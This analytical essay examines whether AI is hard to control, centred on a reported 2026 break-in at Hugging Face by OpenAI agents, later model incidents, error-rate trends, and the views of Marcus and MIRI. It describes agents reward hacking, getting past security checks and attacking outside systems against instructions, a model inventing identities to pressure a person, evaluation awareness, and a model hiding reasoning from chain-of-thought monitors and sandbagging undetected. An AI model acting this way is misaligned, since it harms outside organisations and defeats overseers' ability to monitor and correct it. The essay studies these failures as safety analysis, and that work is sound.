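The behaviour had started at least two months earlier, in training unrelated to hacking. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. The agent tried and failed to get onto the internet. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May some agents had got online, and an OpenAI team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access.

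A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI made repairs and restarted its tests. The incident responders had not understood what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

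OpenAI had also rewarded similar conduct without noticing. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the training that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of cheating and attempts to explore systems outside the task had both become more common as training went on. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that should have stayed private, had risen sharply.

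This is reward hacking, and it explains the events of July better than any theory that the agents rebelled. As with ChatGPT's flattery, OpenAI strengthened a behaviour it did not want and found out only after the behaviour had caused trouble. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. It adds that reward hacks are difficult to separate from acceptable shortcuts, because developers often want agents to find clever ones.

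### Whether the agents went rogue

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who objects to the word "rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thinks the agent simply cheated.

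Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended. He rejected the idea that the model had merely done as it was told, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He did not claim that it had developed malicious goals of its own.

Woodward was speaking about a day after the disclosure, before the METR and Redwood investigators had described the agents' instructions. OpenAI had asked the agents to use one particular flaw and nothing else, and they disobeyed, which counts against the first part of his claim. He was right that they cheated, and right to resist the suggestion of a revolt, because there is little evidence that the agents were hostile to OpenAI. The agents wrote a great deal about fooling the scorer and getting past automated security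 checks, but when Wijk and colleagues looked for signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, they found only rare and weak ones, though they could not rule out stronger examples.

OpenAI's description of the break-in changed over the summer. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. IBTimes UK reports that the company also called it a "warning shot". In a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

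Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was much calmer about the distant future. In November he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame notes that this was his personal judgement and that the investigation had not measured any such risk. The warning that there may be no further warning shots is also a personal judgement rather than a measured result.

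### Why skill made the failure worse

Agents with impossible tasks were in a position a little like that of DeepSeek-V3 when it invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, since they too could not do what the prompt asked. An agent that gave up would score nothing, so almost any other attempt seemed worth making. In both cases, the control failure was in how the system responded to being unable to do the task.

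Greater ability would have prevented the birthday error, but it made the break-in possible, because agents that were worse at hacking would have stayed inside the test however determined they were to pass it. The agent with the spreadsheet task in May also tried to get out, but it failed and so did no harm outside. Making agents more capable can therefore make this kind of failure more serious, unless their respect for limits improves as well.

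To prevent the behaviour, OpenAI had given the agents a rule and tried to isolate them, but it had left out safeguards that it used elsewhere and ignored warnings. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacked systems outside its ExploitGym task. With the software and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. If it holds up, it weakens the second step of the argument that AI is hard to control, because OpenAI had not used its best methods. It also suggests that instructions can steer these models quite well.

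A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If one agent in 10,000 still attacked an outside system, a test with 20,000 independent agents would have about an 86% chance of at least one attack. The agents in July were not independent, because a single agent started the main message board and hundreds of others then used what it and its successors found.

The agents could clearly have done better, at least by stopping. They recognised the limits of their task in writing, and a few acted on them. The break-in was therefore a control failure by the standard that applies to ChatGPT's jailbreaks, although the push towards forbidden behaviour came from other agents rather than from a user.

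The agents also shared one goal, to get a passing score by deception. Individual agents made many mistakes. They formed wrong theories about why their test environments kept resetting, and some crashed their own runs while experimenting. In the hot mess study's terms, their behavior had a lot of variance. But the group could succeed despite these mistakes, because an agent that completed a step could tell the others. If a single agent has a 5% chance of completing a difficult step, 100 agents working independently have a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, chance that at least one will complete it. Random error therefore protects people much less against a group of agents than against one agent working through a long plan alone.

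The problem lasted from May to July, through at least one round of repairs. It may have continued after OpenAI strengthened its security. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and according to IBTimes UK the complaint describes another escape on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the training run went on for two more hours before people intervened. No court has yet tested these claims. In late September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's unauthorised behaviour.

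### Other incidents in 2026

Other companies soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* lists three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models (announced on 30 July), one company hacked by a Meta model (announced in August), and three companies hacked by Google's Gemini in May (which Google confirmed only in September). Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions, while the other three companies traced their cases to badly configured tests that were connected to the internet by mistake.

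Those cases are weaker evidence about the models. If a developer tells an agent to hack a simulated target and accidentally gives it access to real ones, the agent may do what it was told without knowing that anyone could get hurt. That is a serious mistake by the developer, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored what the developer wanted.

In a more troubling case that summer, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. In its review, published on 23 October, Anthropic wrote that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did not reliably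 help. This bears on control because those instructions should have corrected any misunderstanding. Anthropic said that its newer models were less likely to take such destructive actions.

Anthropic also disclosed a case that required little skill, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. The model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam. The incident was closer to a hallucination than to the Hugging Face attack, although the agent had acted on the false information.

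The largest figure came on 26 September, when the Axios story *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Marcus wrote about the "incident toll" the same day but noted that most were not known to have caused harm. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* explains that Axios relied on unnamed sources and used "incident" broadly. The total included successful break-ins, but also attempts to get past a website's restrictions, messages between agents and some routine internal tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave.

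The total is therefore a count of episodes that someone thought worth investigating, not a failure rate. OpenAI says its own review covered millions of runs, so even tens of thousands of episodes might be a small share of them, although the two figures cover different sets.

Narrower counts are much lower. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide. These figures are hard to compare, but both suggest that the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated incident.

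### Poor isolation or the wrong aims

The Associated Press reports that some critics of the industry blame many of these events on the companies' security lapses. They have a strong case in the Hugging Face break-in, which a more careful company using the same models would probably have prevented. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that OpenAI should probably have cut its test off from the outside world, though he did not know how the company had set it up. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the agents seemed neither well contained nor well monitored. OpenAI has since claimed that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

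Better isolation would have stopped the agents without changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI wanted them to attack one program through one flaw, and told them to, but they pursued a passing score instead. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That conclusion is convincing because OpenAI found the same behavior developing in training before the agents reached Hugging Face.

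OpenAI also argues that the incident was an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Impossible tasks aren't rare, though, even if the combination was. OpenAI accidentally created the spreadsheet problem in May, and says it is difficult to make sure every training task can be solved as intended. Customers will also give agents tasks that depend on broken links or missing files. They often want an agent to use the internet and work on their real accounts, so they can't isolate it as thoroughly as a laboratory can.

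The reply about test design is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI gave the agents no credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, and some of them saw no way to contact a person. OpenAI could check this by running the same models on the same unsolved tasks in a properly sealed environment, with credit for an honest report and a person to receive it. If nearly all the agents then stopped and reported the problem, the design of the July test would be mostly to blame. If many still tried to cheat, the habits they learned in training would be the larger problem, and changing the test would not be enough to remove them.

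## Falling error rates: what improvement does to the argument

In September 2026, less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company had tested it on some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents were attempting when they broke in, and had planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was off limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, mounted a serious attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. If the break-in is evidence that AI is hard to control, this result must be some evidence that it is not.

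### Hallucination rates since GPT-4

Hallucination has the longest series of figures. Each row of the table gives the results of one test for several OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

| What the test counts | Models | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 1.1%, 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 7.3%, 8.8%, 5.8% |
| Departures from a supplied text | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 1.8%, 1.49%, 1.4% |
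| Hallucinations reported at Astra's launch | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 12.2%, 4.2% |

Aigazine took the first two rows from an OpenAI system card, which describes thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The third row is from Vectara, which sells AI software and ranks models by hallucination rate, and appears in TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. The last pair is from The Next Web (2026). The tests differ too much to compare one row with another.

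The rates fell in every row of the table, though not steadily. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. Earlier in 2025, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had hallucinated more than their predecessors, and CCStartup reports that OpenAI's own researchers could not fully explain why. The only outside evaluator in the table found hardly any change between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Some tests also make new models look better than they are. OpenAI checked Astra's accuracy on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Suppose an old model and a new one each make mistakes in 5% of all conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test built only from the old model's mistakes, the old model would be wrong 100% of the time and the new one about 5%, so the new model would look twenty times better. Astra's improvement is probably real, but this kind of test can exaggerate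 it.

A lower error rate is evidence of control only if it comes from better steering rather than better knowledge. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test of facts and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. Because the model declined more than half the questions, its error rate does not reflect knowledge alone. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was broken, and Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. Noticing a broken tool takes little skill, so Astra's lower rate looks like a gain in honesty.

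### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

An agent can become more accurate without becoming more dependable. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always solves the same 60% of the tasks, so its owner can assign it those and give the rest to people. The other has a 60% chance of success on any task, so its chance of getting a given task right five times in a row is only about 8% (0.6^5).

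Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. They calculated twelve measures of four qualities:

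- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness:** whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's confidence matches its overall success rate (calibration), and whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong (discrimination).
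- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Reliability rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer rules, but consistency and discrimination improved little. Agents got better at estimating how often they would fail but, at least on GAIA, not much better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

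The separate results matter more for control than the overall one. Rule-breaking is the closest of these measures to a control failure, and it declined. An agent that solves a problem on one attempt and not on the next may be near the limit of its ability. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing something its user doesn't want. Their safety results depend on another language model's judgement of the agents' actions, and two sets of tasks are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general.

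In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they could be wrong. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but its progress is not necessarily slow, and a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. High enough accuracy could also make the other measures unimportant, but they put the level needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% and doubt that language models are on the way there.

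### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR measures progress by the length of task an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a task that takes a person that long.

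The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. These values are from METR's data file as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* read it in early October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
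| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

Anyone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five, and not just half the time, therefore has to give it tasks four to ten times shorter. But the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so dependability on a task of fixed length has improved quickly. METR's curve has roughly the form

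odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^b

At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, which makes b about 0.8 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. On these curves, Opus 4.5 has a 77% chance of success on a task that takes a person one hour, and Mythos Preview has a 91% chance, so the failure rate fell by more than half in five months. This is more hopeful than the GAIA results, though METR's tasks are tidier and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

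Extending the curve to 99% success would give Mythos Preview a horizon of three or four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve is also least trustworthy for tasks this short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. However, it also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

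METR's task suite was also becoming too easy to measure the newest models. METR (2026) noted in January that they already succeeded on most of it, and later called time-horizon values above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new capability evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker where success takes judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Developers can train a model most easily on tasks where a program can check the answer, so the steepest gains may overstate progress on the work that is hardest to supervise.

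Results from real work are lower too. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that the 80% horizon in real work is growing far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Both shares still at least doubled in about seven months, so Naam's argument challenges the forecasts but not the improvement itself.

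Most failures on METR's tasks are capability deficits, and longer time horizons show that these are shrinking. Cheating, by contrast, is a control failure. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The cheating was extensive enough that METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's capability.

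### Why successes have to count as well

Anyone who treats a failure as evidence that AI is hard to control has to treat the absence of that failure as evidence against it. Probability theory requires this. If H is the claim and F a failure, then

P(H) = P(H given F) × P(F) + P(H given no F) × P(no F)

The probability that someone now assigns to AI systems being hard to control is a weighted average of the probabilities they would assign after checking a model for failures and finding one or finding none. If finding a failure would raise that probability, finding none must lower it.

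Good behavior need not change a person's view as much as bad behavior does. In the invented example about Sydney, hostility from a fully trained chatbot raised someone's confidence that standard training does not steer reliably from 50% to 91%. The same example gives politeness an 80% chance if training does not steer reliably and a 98% chance if it does, so a polite chatbot would lower that person's confidence only from 50% to 45%. One well-behaved model is therefore weak evidence, but ten in a row would lower the figure to about 12% if they really were independent tests.

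Astra supplies several successes at once. These are OpenAI's results with some safeguards removed:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a command that a safety check had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. But all three are related tests of one model by its own developer, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

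The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Changing the instructions evidently reduced these attacks greatly but did not eliminate them.

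People who cited Sydney's threats or Sol's conduct as evidence that training does not work should now be less sure of that claim. Reported improvements include honesty about a broken tool, respect for stated limits and resistance to jailbreaks, which now take experts hours instead of minutes. Their confidence need not fall far while most of the evidence comes from developers. Sceptics who argued that nothing could reduce hallucination without a different kind of AI should also be less confident.

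The rule also applies to people who find Astra reassuring. They should have become less confident a few weeks later, when OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour.

### Small errors in long jobs

One reply to falling error rates is that even small errors accumulate over long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 90%. But at that lower rate, a 1,000-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time.

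The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are spread evenly across jobs, and both assumptions are doubtful. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so an error at one step often doesn't ruin the job. Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine jobs out of ten and has a 10% error rate per step in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step jobs, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly.

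Clustering helps a company only if it can tell beforehand which jobs are likely to fail. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, discrimination, the ability to tell likely failures from likely successes, was among the qualities that improved least. Some errors that matter for control also cannot be repaired. An agent can redo a wrong calculation, but it cannot take back a message or restore a database that has no copy. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

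Compounding matters more because people respond to improvements by giving agents longer jobs. Suppose a company always assigns the longest jobs its agents can finish 80% of the time. Even after the agents become much better and their 80% horizon grows, one job in five still fails, and the failed jobs are larger.

### Fewer errors per task but many more tasks

Total harm can grow while the error rate falls. If a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one but people use it a hundred times as much, they will see ten times as many failures.

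Use need not grow that much to offset a lower error rate. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Its monitor flagged 73 for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). At those rates, the total number of such actions returns to its old level once use slightly more than doubles. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. If use rose in step with spending and continued at that pace, it would offset Astra's improvement in less than two months. One month's change is weak support for a projection, but the calculation shows how little growth is needed.

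This reply is sound as a warning about harm but much weaker as a defence of the claim that AI is hard to control. If failures increase only because a model is used more, the increase gives no new evidence about how well developers can steer it. The failure rate is the right measure of that. The total becomes decisive when a single failure would be intolerable, because the expected number of failures across all attempts must then be well below one, however much the rate has improved.

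Unreliability also limits how much AI is used. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to remain a barrier to deploying agents, which is partly why they are fairly calm about control even though they document slow progress on reliability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without needing a technical breakthrough. This barrier protects customers, but most of the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models.

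### Errors that tests may not reveal

Developers train away the faults they find. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, training and testing could lower its measured error rate more than they improve its behaviour outside tests.

Models increasingly write about being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found them in 41% of runs at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. In one Apollo scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not consider Astra's low figures substantial evidence either way, because Astra often suspected a test and Apollo had little time to investigate.

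How much could this hide? Take the worst case, in which a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Its rate in situations that it does not recognise is then

measured rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises half the tests, its true rate is twice the measured one, so Astra's falsification rate would rise from 0.17% to about 0.34%, still far below Sol's. A model would have to recognise nine tests in ten to hide a tenfold difference. When OpenAI set aside the coding tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

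The calculation fails if models recognise tests without mentioning it in their written reasoning, because those mentions are mostly what researchers count. It also fails if a model recognises mainly the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, which is plausible because those tests are often the most contrived.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, or it may behave worse rather than better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive far more often when it concluded that the situation was real. But an agent that believes nothing around it is real may also be more willing to attack, and models from other companies had taken forbidden actions on real systems after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. The UK AI Security Institute often saw Astra consider the possibility that its hacking tasks were simulated, but could not tell how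 much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the test would exaggerate the danger.

So this reply justifies giving less weight to good results, but not ignoring them. The best additional evidence would come from real use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. OpenAI now monitors Astra's use of tools outside the company as well as inside, which should supply some of that evidence if the monitoring captures the relevant behavior.

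### The argument that falling rates leave standing

Language model failures are the basis for two arguments that AI systems are hard to control. The first is that models often do what their developers tried to prevent, which becomes less persuasive as error rates fall. The second is that developers cannot predict or explain how a model will behave, so they have little basis for trusting it in new situations. Falling error rates weaken this second argument only if someone understands why they fell, or at least could have predicted that they would. This is why Karnofsky feared that a less strange Bing would falsely reassure people.

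Astra shows that a model can break fewer rules and still be harder to monitor. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra broke fewer rules than Sol, but when it did misbehave, its chain of thought was less likely to contain evidence. Telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to write less. When OpenAI asked it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without being detected.

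OpenAI did not know why this had happened. The model's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. The company was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, and quite confident that a change in the model's design was not the cause. It had found only that this control correlated with another new strength, the ability to do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. If the trend continues in later models, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

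Prediction can improve without a full explanation, and there are signs that it has. Before staff used Astra widely, OpenAI replayed those 54,218 tasks to estimate how often it would misbehave. But a replay works best for familiar tasks, and the second argument is about unfamiliar ones.

Developers could measure whether they are getting better at predicting the effects of training. Before training a model, a company would write down how it expected a long list of behaviours to change, including several it was not trying to affect. Outsiders would then check the results to see whether the forecasts were more accurate than a guess that nothing would change. The flattery in 2025 and Astra's less revealing chain of thought would probably both have counted as misses. A series of good forecasts would weaken the second argument even if error rates stopped falling.

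## The same failures read two ways: Gary Marcus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Gary Marcus doubts that language models will ever lead to human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects AI that surpasses people to wipe them out unless somebody stops its development. Both nevertheless argue that developers cannot control the models they already have, Marcus in his essay of June 2025 and MIRI in its undated memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. The memo cites papers from 2026, so MIRI must have finished it at least half a year after Marcus's essay.

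### The evidence they share

Four of their examples overlap:

| Failure | Marcus's reading | MIRI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models blackmailed an executive in a fictional company | Nobody in the industry knows how to stop it | Models behave unethically in the service of goals |
| Models let an executive die in the same study | Written instructions failed, though no model wants to kill anyone | Models are willing to kill, and reason their way to it |
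| Users jailbreak models | Claude does not really understand its instructions | A friendly manner says little about what lies behind it |
| Grok disobeyed Elon Musk | Even the owner cannot control it | Developers grow AI without designing it, and can only patch its faults |

The overlap is smaller than it looks in the table. The first two rows come from one study, by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, and Marcus and MIRI quote the same sentence from it. Marcus adds that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use, which MIRI leaves out. The Grok row combines two episodes. Marcus wrote about a night in June 2025 when Musk called his own chatbot's behaviour shameful, while MIRI mainly discusses Grok's praise of Hitler in July.

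The examples that Marcus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not share fit their different views. Marcus begins with ChatGPT's false claim to have read essays by the writer Amanda Guinzburg. He also mentions a model that wrote such bad code that it offered to kill itself. Both are breakdowns that make the technology look poor.

MIRI pays little attention to ordinary false answers and focuses on failures that required skill. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, a server that the model o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 scanned its surroundings, got into the program running the test, and wrote start-up instructions that copied the secret file to the model. MIRI says a less capable model might have stopped when the server was missing. But MIRI mentions no instruction that forbade what o1 did, so the case is weaker evidence about control than the Hugging Face break-in,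 where the agents had such an instruction.

MIRI's largest numbers are also its least certain. It blames AI for an outbreak of psychosis in 2025, and cites an estimate of about 76,000 conversations a day with "severe reality distortion potential" and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. A conversation with that potential does not necessarily distort the user's beliefs, and a user's vulnerability is not a fault in the model. The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, ChatGPT told a mechanic who had asked for help with troubleshooting and translation that he had brought it to life and had access to plans for teleporters.

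### Marcus from mediocre AI to a recall

In March 2023, a few weeks after Sydney's threats, Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that AI does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. He did not expect rapidly self-improving machines any time soon, but he worried about what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but has many users and wide access to the world. The company Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software. Marcus thought power mattered most and often came down to access, and he pointed out that one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

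Marcus expected most of the near-term harm to come from criminals and terrorists. He signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the Taipei Times that the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete". He thought it was more concrete that someone might use AI to manipulate the markets, and that the United States might wrongly blame Russia and end up in a nuclear war.

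By June 2025 Marcus saw four choices. Society could hope that more data would make language models wise and honest, shut them down until someone solved the problems, make companies pay for major harms, or develop different systems that follow instructions. He thought a shutdown had almost no chance, though it was not obviously a bad idea, and he put his hopes in different systems.

Marcus was also less worried than MIRI. That September, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He found things worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest", and advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book.

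The incidents of 2026 changed what Marcus asked for. On 31 August, in the PBS interview *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he wanted companies to monitor their agents and test the sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, with criminal liability if they failed to do so and caused harm. Four weeks later, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. On 10 October, after The New York Times reported a fairly serious incident at Anthropic, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) repeated the call for a recall and compared these agents to cars with defective brakes.

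Marcus says that all this was foreseeable and he foresaw it. He is largely right about access, since he warned the US Senate about agents in May 2023. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not mediocre at hacking, and no criminal was directing them.

The recall also would not have prevented that break-in. It would have taken products off the market, but most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. The rules on monitoring and sandboxes that Marcus proposed in August fit the July failure much better.

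### MIRI's steps to extinction

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which the institute revised in 2025, sets out the reasoning that its memo leaves in the background:

1. AI will not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. AI may also speed up its own improvement.
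2. A superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can still prevent this if they act forcefully enough.

MIRI therefore expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

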